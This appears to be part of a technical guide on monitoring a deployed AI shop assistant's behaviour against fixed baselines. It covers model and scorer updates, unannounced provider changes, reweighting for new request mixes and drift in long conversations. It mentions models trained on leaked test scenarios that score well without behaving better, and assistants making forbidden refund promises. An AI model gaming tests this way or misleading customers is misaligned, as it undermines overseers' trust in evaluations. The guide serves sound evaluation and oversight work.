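| System prompt | Compare scenarios that have the same right answer under both prompts | Scenarios whose right answer has changed |
| Tools | Compare the old categories of answer, if the tools return the same facts | Categories that leave out what the new tools can do |
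| Reasoning budget | Compare the two settings | Any conclusion that the weights have changed |
| Serving software | Keep everything, if a test rules out an important change | The limits, if it does not |
| Scorer | Nothing, until the new scorer has marked the stored answers | The recorded rate, variances and limits |

Old alarm limits can be badly misleading after the weights change. Suppose an update lowers the shop assistant's rate of forbidden promises from 10% to 4%. If the rate later rose back to 10%, it would have more than doubled, but it would not trigger an alarm because it would still be within the old limits of 6.2% and 13.8%. The updated assistant needs limits based on its own rate and variances.

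Fine-tuning is also partly random, so two training runs on the same data produce different models. Kaplan trained Llama on harmful advice twice with different random seeds, and self-interest worsened by 31 points in one version and 25 in the other. The two results agree within their margins of error, but a team that retrains a model should still measure the version it will deploy.

A new system prompt can change which answer is right. If the shop extends its refund deadline, the model may now promise a refund to a customer who would have missed the old deadline by a day. If this affects 12 of the 100 scenarios, the shop can leave those 12 out of both measurements and compare the other 88, because it kept its results for each scenario. The standard error rises only from 1.27 points to 1.36.

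New tools allow behaviour that the old baseline could not have recorded. If the shop lets the assistant issue refunds, the assistant can grant one it shouldn't without promising anything in writing. The rate of forbidden promises might fall while the shop loses more money. The shop needs a new category for refunds issued, and it should test the old assistant with the same tool while that assistant is still available, so that the new category has a baseline.

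A baseline measured with reasoning on can't replace one measured with reasoning off, as Kaplan's hidden 30-point shift showed. The setting can also change without the operator knowing, because the provider chooses the default. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that on 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort of Claude Code, its programming assistant, from high to medium because some users were waiting a very long time for answers. Internal tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks. Users soon complained that the tool seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. If a team had recorded the setting only as "default", its configuration record would not have shown the change.

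New serving software is not supposed to change the model's behaviour, so an equivalence test is the natural check. If the new software passes with the shop's 5-point margin, the shop can keep its baseline and limits.

### Running the old and the new side by side

Comparing new answers with stored ones mixes the effect of an update with the effects of everything else that has changed since the shop collected the stored ones, such as the provider's hardware or server load. To separate these effects, the shop can rerun the old configuration alongside the new one, alternating between them on the same scenarios. Kaplan similarly advises teams that fine-tune a model to test the original and fine-tuned versions twice each on the same server.

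Suppose the shop runs each scenario four times with the old assistant and four times with the new one. It first compares the old assistant's fresh answers with the baseline to see whether conditions have changed. That comparison has the usual standard error of 1.27 points. The difference between the new and old assistants' fresh answers estimates the effect of the update, with a standard error of 1.64 points. If the old assistant still matches its baseline, the shop can pool all 24 of the old assistant's runs per scenario, which lowers the standard error of the effect to 1.25 points. However, if conditions have shifted too little for the shop to notice, pooling makes that shift part of the measured effect.

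Real updates often change several components together. In another invented case, the shop adopts a new model and a new prompt, and the rate rises from 10% to 16%. It then tests the other two combinations:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | 10% | 11% |
| **New model** | 11% | 16% |

Either change alone adds one point, but together they add six. The extra effect of the combination, called the interaction, is

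$$(16 - 11) - (11 - 10) = 4 \text{ points}.$$

If the shop had changed the model and the prompt one at a time, it would have blamed whichever it changed second for five of the six points. Changing one component at a time is still the right way to look for a cause, but the shop also has to test the combination it will use.

Measuring an interaction takes many answers because four rates contribute noise instead of two. With 400 answers in each cell and the baseline's run-to-run variance, the standard error is 2.3 points, and the smallest interaction the shop could reliably detect is 6.5 points. With 2,000 answers in each cell, the smallest detectable interaction falls to 2.9 points.

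For example, on 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the tool to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer. According to InfoQ (2026), weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During a later investigation, Anthropic ran a wider set of ablations, tests that remove one piece of a system at a time, and found a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Anthropic says the instruction reduced quality in combination with other changes to the prompt.

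If the 3% means three percentage points, a drop of that size is easy to miss. The invented shop would need 229 scenarios to detect it reliably, even with 20 baseline runs of each.

### When the old model is gone

Once the provider retires the old model, the shop can't run it beside its successor, test it with a new prompt or try a new scenario on it. If the new assistant's rate is higher, the shop will know that something differs but may never find out which component caused it.

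Providers can retire models quickly. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) tested whether features of generated text, such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary, can reveal that a provider has replaced a model. Four of the five OpenAI models they used were no longer available by January 2024, more than a year before the paper's date. Anyone who wants to extend the comparison has to use the texts the researchers saved.

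When a provider announces a retirement date, the shop should therefore run the old and new models side by side before that date. It should also record the old model's behaviour in any settings it has neglected, such as with reasoning off, and in any scenarios it plans to add. A team using an openly available model can avoid most of this loss by keeping a copy of the weights and the serving software.

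### Replacing the scorer

The scorer is usually a hosted model too, and its provider may also retire it. Suppose the shop's new scorer is stricter and would mark 13% of the baseline answers instead of 10%. If the shop switched scorers but kept its old limits, an unchanged assistant would set off the alarm in about one in four weekly checks.

The shop can fix this if it has kept every answer. The new scorer marks all 2,000, and the shop recalculates the rate, the variances and the limits. This works even after the old assistant is gone, because it requires no new answers. Kaplan did the same when he had a second model grade replies that his first scorer had already sorted into categories.

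The stored record has to contain everything that might be needed to rescore the replies later. Kaplan kept each reply with its reasoning, the reason the reply ended, the token counts, the scorer's output and the configuration. The shop should add the tool calls and what the tools returned. The scorer's verdicts alone would be useless here, because nobody can convert one scorer's 10% into another scorer's figure without the replies.

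While both scorers are available, the shop should also have both mark a batch of new answers. If the new scorer's result is three points higher than the old scorer's on the old assistant's answers but eight points higher on the new assistant's, the two scorers give different estimates of how much the behaviour changed. People then need to read the answers that the scorers marked differently before the shop chooses either figure.

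### The choice of reference changes the finding

Kaplan's fine-tuned models show that the choice of reference model can hide a change in behaviour. After training only on correct, harmless medical advice, Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests was 19 points lower than before, and Qwen's was 31 points lower with reasoning off. With reasoning on, Qwen's drop was 9 points, which was within the noise. A researcher who used the unmodified model as the reference would report that training had weakened refusals, but one who used the correct-advice version would miss that loss because the reference already included it.

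Kaplan had not planned these comparisons, and they rest on only 35 questions. His minimum detectable changes imply 95% intervals of roughly 5 to 33 points for Llama and 15 to 47 for Qwen. The losses are probably real, but their size is very uncertain.

A change can look larger or smaller when measured against the unmodified model instead of the correct-advice version. With reasoning on, the Qwen version trained on harmful advice refused 62% of harmful requests, 16 points below the correct-advice version and 25 below the unmodified model. On self-interest with reasoning off, the harmful-advice version gave acceptable answers 45% of the time, 43 points below the correct-advice version but 38 below the unmodified model, because training on correct advice had slightly raised the rate.

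The correct-advice version suited Kaplan's question about the harmful content. A shop deciding whether to release a fine-tuned assistant should compare it with its current assistant, because customers will experience the whole difference between them. If the new assistant is worse, the shop can look for the cause by training another version without the suspicious data, using the same number of examples and the same settings. Comparing the two new versions shows whether the suspicious data caused the decline or whether any fine-tuning of this kind would have.

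### Changes that nobody announces

All of this assumes that the shop knows about the change. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for unannounced ones by monitoring 189 hosted models from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. Each request contained only the letter "x" and asked for one token in reply, together with the log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers averaged them over a window of 24 requests and compared each window with the one before:

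$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)}-\bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|,$$

where $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ in the two windows. They flagged a change only if $S$ was above 1, which means that the tokens' probabilities had typically changed by a factor of nearly three. It also had to be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

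They found 37 suspected changes on 29 of the models. They watched the models for a combined 42.8 years, so the average was 0.86 changes per model per year. Rates varied widely between providers, from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to none on the 19 OpenAI models. Thirty-four of the 37 were on models with openly available weights, where a customer might expect the most stability.

Nobody has confirmed these changes. The researchers asked four providers about some of them. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The method can't distinguish new weights from new hardware. One flagged change seems to have been superficial, since the probabilities stayed the same and only the text attached to them changed. The strict threshold would also have missed many small changes. OpenRouter connects customers to many providers, but only 23%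 of the models the researchers could reach through it supply log probabilities. The count therefore suggests that unannounced changes are common at some providers, but it doesn't estimate the rate for the whole market.

Such changes can affect behaviour. The ChatGPT-5 reversal mentioned earlier comes from *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), a study of how ChatGPT responds to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Kimi K2 played the user in 14 conversations of 20 turns, and a date-stamped version of GPT-5 graded every reply for harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, and helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. The researchers tested the model served under the name gpt-5-chat-latest in October 2025 and compared the results with an existing benchmark's August results from the same 14 opening prompts. Harmful behaviour was about ten times as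 common as helpful behaviour in August, but in October helpful behaviour was more common by a similar factor.

The older ChatGPT-4o, tested over the same period for comparison, had roughly the same results both times. That makes it less likely that the simulated user or the grader caused the reversal, since a change in either should have affected both models. A team can add the same safeguard by keeping a fixed model on its own hardware and including it in every check.

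Using a dated version removes part of the problem of a model changing under one name, though the servers can still change, and a provider could break its promise not to alter the model. Kirgis and colleagues go too far in concluding that safety testing is practically pointless if a model can change this much. They tested an undated name, and the log-probability study found no changes in OpenAI's models, at least one of which had a dated name.

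A baseline taken in the chat product also doesn't apply to the programming interface, or vice versa. ChatGPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the chat product as through the interface, even though OpenAI offers the interface version for evaluating the chat model's behaviour.

### Why Anthropic's evaluations missed three faults

A provider can also change its own models' behaviour by accident and take weeks to notice. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in its servers that made Claude's answers worse in August and September of that year:

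- From 5 August, some requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. A routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers on 29 August made it worse, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters.
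- New code for choosing tokens, also deployed on 25 August, exposed a hidden fault in a compiler, the software that prepares a program for the hardware. It sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. An earlier workaround for a related problem had been concealing it.

Anthropic normally checks its systems with benchmarks and safety evaluations, and releases changes to a small group first. It explains that the evaluations didn't capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. It also relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. The faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to have no common cause. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the traffic change.

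A fault that affects only some answers is also hard to detect from the overall rate. If it affects a share $a$ of answers and raises the behaviour rate among them by $\Delta$, the overall rate rises by only $a\Delta$. The invented shop's weekly check reliably detects a rise of 4.9 points. Even a fault affecting 16% of requests would have to raise the rate among those answers by about 31 points for the check to detect it reliably. At 0.8% of requests, a fault could raise the overall rate by at most 0.8 points. Averages can also hide how unevenly users are harmed. In Anthropic's case, follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more than others.

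Searching for answers that should never occur works better for this kind of fault. If a stray foreign character appeared in 0.8% of the shop's answers, a check of 400 answers would have a 96% chance of including at least one. Anthropic has added tests for unexpected characters before deployment, developed more sensitive evaluations, and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. Testing on those systems matters because a test on a separate, correctly configured server can't detect a routing fault, so the shop should also send its scenarios through the same route as its customers' messages.

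### Fixed and rolling baselines

A team that expects frequent changes could use a *rolling* baseline, which compares each measurement with the previous one, as the log-probability study did. This is good for finding sudden jumps, but it can miss slow change, such as the rate in the earlier example that rose by one point a month.

Suppose the shop's rate starts at 10% and rises by two points a month, and the shop collects 400 answers each month. The smallest change it can reliably detect between two such months is 4.6 points, so it uses that as its limit:

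| Month | True rate | Change from previous month | Change from fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 2 points | 2 points |
| 2 | 14% | 2 points | 4 points |
| 3 | 16% | 2 points | **6 points** |
| 6 | 22% | 2 points | **12 points** |
| 12 | 34% | 2 points | **24 points** |

The rate more than triples in a year, but the true change from one month to the next never exceeds the limit. The change from the fixed baseline exceeds the limit in the third month.

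Sampling noise makes the contrast less absolute. If the run-to-run variance grows with the rate, noise will push the measured monthly change over 4.6 points once or twice in the year. Each alarm would probably look false, because the following month would seem normal. The fixed baseline has about an 82% chance of setting off the alarm in month three and a 98% chance in month four, and it would keep setting it off until somebody acted.

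That persistence is a nuisance once the team has accepted a change. Leshin and colleagues' Stability Monitor handles this by automatically making the latest fingerprint the new baseline after each alarm. In their controlled tests, each change produced one alarm, followed by stability. But one provider of Kimi K2 set off an alarm at nearly every fingerprint, so the system must have replaced that provider's baseline nearly every time, which made it a rolling baseline in practice.

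Automatically replacing the baseline suits a service that only logs when a model's output changed. It would be dangerous for the shop, because a bad update that raised the rate from 10% to 16% would set off one alarm and then become the new baseline. The shop can compare the same answers with the previous month's result to date a sudden change, and with the fixed baseline to decide whether the assistant has got worse.

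### When to record a new baseline

The shop needs a new baseline when it deliberately adopts a new configuration, such as a new model that it has compared with the old one and found acceptable. It also needs one when it has traced an alarm to a lasting change that it can't reverse and has decided to accept, such as a provider's permanent move to different hardware. If it replaces the scorer, it needs to recalculate the baseline from the stored answers. Frequent alarms with no known cause are not a good reason for a new baseline, which would stop the alarms without explaining them.

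Each new baseline should meet the same standard as the first, with 20 runs of each scenario spread over several days. If the shop also runs the old assistant 20 times per scenario over the same days, the difference between the two has a standard error of 0.73 points, and the shop can detect a change of about 2.1 points. The shop should record the date, the reason for the replacement and who approved it.

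The first baseline is still needed because small accepted changes add up. Suppose four successive updates each raise the rate by two points. Each would probably pass the shop's 5-point equivalence test against the version before it, yet together they would raise the rate from 10% to 18%. The shop should also test every new version against the first baseline, with the same 5-point margin. The third update would exceed that margin, because it would take the rate six points above the original.

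The shop can run this direct test only if it keeps using some of its original scenarios. Otherwise it has to estimate the total change by adding up separate side-by-side comparisons, and their errors accumulate. If each comparison uses fresh runs and has a standard error of 0.73 points, the total after $k$ updates has a standard error of $0.73\sqrt{k}$, or about 1.5 points after four. If the scoring also favoured the new version every time, for example by missing the new version's vaguer promises, that bias would grow in proportion to the number of updates, and more runs would not reduce it.

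## When the inputs change: telling new requests from new behaviour

The invented shop puts the same 100 scenarios to its assistant every week, so its customers can't affect the result. In practice, though, if customers begin to send harder requests, more of them will receive false refund promises, even though the assistant would answer any given request exactly as before. A shop that also scores real conversations will see the rate of false promises rise, and it needs to know whether the requests or the assistant changed.

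### The same assistant with a worse rate

Suppose the invented shop scores 1,000 randomly chosen refund requests each month. It sorts them into routine requests (clearly covered by the policy), ambiguous requests (missing an important fact) and high-pressure requests (where the customer pleads or threatens). The sample includes easy requests as well as disputes, so its overall rate may differ from the 10% on the scenarios.

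| Kind of request | Failure rate | April requests | April failures | December requests | December failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 2% | 700 | 14 | 500 | 10 |
| Ambiguous | 10% | 250 | 25 | 350 | 35 |
| High-pressure | 40% | 50 | 20 | 150 | 60 |
| All | | 1,000 | 59 (5.9%) | 1,000 | 105 (10.5%) |

The overall rate nearly doubles while the rate for each kind stays the same. Only the *scenario mix* has changed, meaning the weight of each kind in the overall rate.

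To allow for this, the shop can *reweight* its April baseline. It keeps April's failure rates and applies them to December's mix:

$$0.50\times 2\% + 0.35\times 10\% + 0.15\times 40\% = 10.5\%.$$

An unchanged assistant would produce a rate of 10.5% in December, so observing that rate would be no sign that its behaviour had changed. An observed 8% would be higher than April's 5.9% but 2.5 points better than expected. The harder mix would have added 4.6 points and better behaviour would have removed 2.5, for a net rise of 2.1 points.

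The shop should still look at each kind of request separately, because the December total of 105 failures could also consist of 25 routine, 35 ambiguous and 45 high-pressure ones. In that case, the routine failure rate would have risen from 2% to 5% and the high-pressure rate would have fallen from 40% to 30%, but the overall rate would not show either change.

Anthropic (2026) breaks down a difference in a similar way in the June report of its Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude. A classifier rated how much decision-making users left to Claude, from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in Anthropic's chat and Cowork products. About two thirds of that gap came from users delegating more on the same tasks, and the rest came from a different mix of outputs.

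### What reweighting assumes

*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) formalises the method. Each test item is weighted by its kind's share of real use divided by that kind's share of the test. An April high-pressure request would count three times, because its kind grew from 5% to 15%. The method assumes that behaviour within each kind stays the same and that the test contains every kind found in real use. Zhang and colleagues tested their estimates for separate kinds of question on eight benchmarks, but they support the reweighted score only with theory.

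Requests also have to be sorted into the right categories. Suppose the shop's classifier wrongly labels 5% of routine requests as high-pressure. April's high-pressure group would then contain 85 requests instead of 50, and its failure rate would appear to be 24% instead of 40%. Reweighting would predict a failure rate of 8.7% for December, so an unchanged assistant's actual rate of 10.5% would look like a rise of nearly 2 points. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of scoring models, makes the related point that the failure of one weighting method doesn't prove that the relationship between inputs and labels has changed.

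The shop should sort requests by the customer's messages alone. If it sorted them by how the whole conversation went, some high-pressure requests would count as routine if the assistant got better at calming people. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) takes a similar precaution when it reweights test questions by difficulty. It defines difficulty by the average performance of several models, so one model's weaknesses don't determine the groups.

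Even with sound categories, the result depends on which ones the analyst chooses. In its March report on Claude's use, Anthropic (2026) found that the success rate of conversations was about 5 percentage points higher for people who had signed up at least six months earlier than for newer users. The gap shrank to about 3 points within the same narrow tasks, but was about 4 after further adjustments for the model, the purpose and the country.

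### A few requests can dominate the uncertainty

If the scored requests are independent, the variance of the reweighted rate is

$$\sum_k w_k^2\,\frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{n_k},$$

where $w_k$ is the share of kind $k$ in the new mix, $p_k$ its baseline failure rate and $n_k$ the number of baseline requests. For the shop, this gives a standard error of 1.3 points. High-pressure requests make up 15% of December's mix but contribute 68% of the variance, because April's sample contained only 50 of them.

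With December's sampling error included, the standard error of the difference is 1.5 points, so the margin of error is 3 points. The observed 8% is an improvement of 2.5 points, which is within that margin, so sampling error alone could explain it.

If the shop had scored the same number of requests in April but chosen 300 routine, 400 ambiguous and 300 high-pressure ones, the margin would have been 2.3 points, small enough to detect the improvement. It would have needed at least 6,000 refund requests that month to find 300 high-pressure ones, and it would have had to weight each kind by its true share when calculating April's overall rate.

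A common check is the *effective sample size*, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026), two reweighted samples kept about 75% and 79% of their original size by this measure. The shop's April sample would keep 77%, but this overstates its precision because the measure ignores how much the answers vary within each kind of request. The 1,000 April requests would estimate December's rate only about as precisely as 490 requests with December's mix.

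### Noticing that the requests have changed

The mix of real requests can change quickly. Anthropic found that between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on Claude.ai and personal use rose from 35% to 42%, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. In its June report, personal use was around 35% on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Requests about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. If the shop compared a Monday sample with a Saturday one, it could easily mistake a change in requests for a change in its assistant's behaviour.

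A trend in one product may not hold in another. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports that information gathering, a relatively complex kind of request, rose from 12.7% to 19.2% of tasks in Bing Copilot but fell from 22.7% to 11.3% in WildChat. Requests can also change when the model does. In a collection of ChatGPT histories, *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that programming was 52% less common with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5, and health questions were 33% more common. Comparing raw failure rates from before and after such a switch would therefore mix the effects of the new model and the new requests.

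A team can detect a change in the mix of requests by tracking the share of each kind. If the requests haven't been categorised, the team can compare the texts themselves. *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023) describes an early method that groups the baseline texts into clusters by meaning and tracks each cluster's share. Using more clusters made the method more sensitive, but the gains levelled off at 6 to 10 clusters, and each cluster needs enough texts.

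*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) measured the overlap between groups of WildChat requests with MAUVE, a score that is near 1 when two collections are very similar. Randomly drawn pairs of samples scored 0.96, which serves as a null test. Requests from different periods averaged 0.54, and requests from different regions averaged 0.05.

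The abstract also reports a "73% average loss" in performance. Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on one group's requests and compared their answers with those of models fine-tuned on the group being tested. The mismatched models lost 73% of these comparisons on average, which doesn't mean their accuracy fell by 73%. Where the groups differed only in time, the mismatched models lost 44% and won 37%. The study shows the value of matching training data to the group being tested, but not that an unchanged assistant would fail more often as its customers' requests change.

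A monitor that reads only the assistant's answers can't separate the two causes. *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026) proposes watching word frequencies in a model's output, and notes that new requests, attacks and wrong settings would all disturb them. By contrast, Chauvin and colleagues send the same one-letter request every time, so customers can't influence their check. The shop's fixed scenarios have the same advantage, and it can read them together with the reweighted rate:

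| Fixed scenarios | Real requests, compared with the reweighted baseline | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No change | No difference | At most, the mix has changed |
| No change | Different | The scenarios or categories miss something about the new requests |
| Changed | Different | The assistant or the scorer has changed |
| Changed | No difference | The change affects situations that are rare in real use, or only tests |

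These are starting points for an investigation, since noise can hide a change in either column.

### What reweighting cannot repair

**New kinds of request.** If the shop starts selling gift cards, customers will ask for refunds on them, and the baseline has no failure rate for those requests to reweight. Gupta and colleagues' method assigns every text to the nearest old cluster, so it might count gift cards as sale items. A growing share of requests that fit no category is a better sign of new kinds of request, so the classifier needs a "none of these" option. If 5% of December's requests fell into it, the expected overall failure rate could be anywhere from 10% to 15%, depending on how the assistant handles them. The remedy is to read those requests and write scenarios for them. Almost all the tasks in the February sample in Anthropic's March report had appeared in earlier samples, which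 is somewhat reassuring for general use.

**New languages.** The sign is a rising share of messages in a language that the scenarios don't use. The shop should have a fluent speaker translate the scenarios and record a separate baseline for that language. It also has to recheck the scorer, because one that catches 90% of false promises in English may catch fewer in French. Other languages can enter the data unnoticed. Seegmiller and Preum restricted their study to English, yet their example of a request from Paris is in French, so language may explain part of the difference between regions.

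**Right answers that have changed.** Suppose a new law gives the invented shop's customers 30 days to return goods instead of 14. An assistant that refuses a refund on day 20 was right before the law and is wrong after it, even though its behaviour hasn't changed. The shop can notice this when staff begin to disagree with the scorer about scenarios that depend on the same fact. It should record which facts each right answer depends on and when somebody last checked them. When a fact changes, the shop should drop the affected scenarios from both measurements, as it would after a policy change, and write replacements.

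**Scenarios that have entered training data.** A model trained on the scenarios may handle them well without behaving better elsewhere. In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) compare this to pupils coached for a known exam, and recommend adaptive and automatically generated scenarios. Their argument is conceptual, and they report no test of the remedy.

Leaked scenarios can affect the results only after the weights change. The sign of a leak is that a new model improves on the old scenarios but not on unpublished ones of the same kinds. The shop should therefore keep some scenarios unpublished and run them on the old model too, to check whether they are simply harder. With 100 scenarios in each set, four runs per model and the planning value of $D = 0.01$, the shop could reliably detect a difference of about 7.6 points between the two improvements, but it could miss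 a smaller one. If it finds a difference, it should retire the leaked scenarios.

### Longer conversations

Short scenarios can't show how the assistant behaves after 30 messages, and a new mix of topics can make conversations longer. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found an average of 1.05 turns for greetings, 1.35 for translation, and more for learning and advice. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) collects real conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply was acceptable but a later one broke a requirement. A test with one message would have missed all of these failures. However, the researchers chose the conversations for this pattern, so they don't show how common it is.

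Rath (2026) makes the most dramatic claims in *Agent Drift*, a January paper about groups of agents that work together. Rath takes the first 20 interactions of each task as the baseline and combines 12 measures into a stability index. Drift appears after a median of 73 interactions, and the success rate is 87.3% for stable systems and 50.6% for drifting ones. Rath also claims that tests of fewer than 50 turns would catch only a quarter of the eventual cases of drift.

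All of these figures come from 847 simulated workflows. Rath modelled the "behavioral characteristics" of GPT-4 and Claude models and set the correct results through the simulation's parameters. The size of the decline therefore depends on the simulation's assumptions, which the paper doesn't explain well enough to judge. Some of the comparisons are also circular. The stability index includes how often people have to intervene, and Rath then presents more frequent intervention as a consequence of a low index. The limitations section refers to data from financial services and to observation periods of up to 18 months, but the method described includes only simulated versions of both. The paper gives a reason to test long interactions and a list of things to measure, but no estimate of how much real agents decline.

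Long conversations can make a model much less accurate. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, gave three older models, including GPT-4o-mini, 100-turn conversations in which they had to keep track of things such as a budget or stock. Although the questions stayed equally difficult, accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within 20 turns. When a program replaced the history with a correct summary, accuracy was 52 to 59 percentage points higher. The models' answers remained coherent as accuracy fell, so a monitor that didn't have the right answers would have given little warning. However, the test measured record-keeping, and a customer's refund request usually requires much less of it.

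Behaviour doesn't have to worsen gradually. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models at several points in one long, real coding session. They asked questions such as which programming language the model preferred, and scored from 0 to 3 how closely each reply kept to an assistant's usual manner. 17 of the models scored at least 0.3 lower in the session than after meaningless text of the same length. The drop had often appeared by the first measurement. It mostly concerns style, but some models also got worse at following formatting instructions.

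Drift also depends on the subject and the model. In 449 sessions between older adults and a voice assistant, *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) found that drift rose from 3% of replies to a peak of 38% in sessions on physical wellness, but never exceeded 11% in those on social wellness. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured models' internal activity and found drift mostly in conversations about therapy and philosophy, while coding conversations remained stable. Ding and colleagues found the opposite for coding, perhaps because their sessions were much longer or because they used a different measure. In tests of child safety, *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) found that weaker models declined over several turns, while some stronger ones stayed level or improved on several measures.

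The shop should therefore track the length of its conversations and the failure rate at each stage. If long conversations become common, it can borrow Ding and colleagues' method of copying a conversation at a chosen point, asking the test question in the copy, and then discarding the copy. The shop could save a few openings of 5 and 20 messages from real conversations, with names removed, and run its scenarios after each. Each length needs its own baseline. The saved openings contain the old assistant's replies, so they are less realistic for a new assistant that would have answered differently.

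### Adding scenarios without breaking the comparison

Suppose the invented shop writes 20 scenarios about gift cards, and the assistant makes forbidden promises in 30% of the runs. Adding these scenarios to the shop's existing 100 would raise the overall rate from 10% to 13.3%. Under the shop's rules, that result is inconclusive, so the shop would have to collect more answers even though the assistant hasn't changed.

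The shop should keep the original 100 as a fixed core and report the new scenarios separately at first. The core rate then remains comparable with the baseline, and the shop can track the gift-card rate separately from the start. Ding and colleagues do something similar in their benchmark. They ask the same 25 questions in every session and store the results by session, so they can add a newly donated session without rerunning the old ones.

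Before adding the new scenarios to the overall rate, the shop needs to prepare them the same way as the core and, where possible, run them on older configurations. It can then publish a combined rate from a stated date and keep reporting the core rate. The combined rate should weight gift-card disputes by their share of all disputes, not by the number of scenarios the shop wrote. If they make up 5% of disputes, the combined rate is 11%.

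The core will shrink as the shop retires scenarios that have leaked or whose right answers have changed. The shop can recalculate the original baseline from the remaining scenarios, but less precisely. If it retires ten a year, 50 will remain after five years, and the smallest rise that a weekly check reliably detects will grow from 4.9 points to 6.9. The shop cares about rises of 5 points, so it should start adding replacements well before then and run them alongside the core while enough original scenarios remain to link the two sets.
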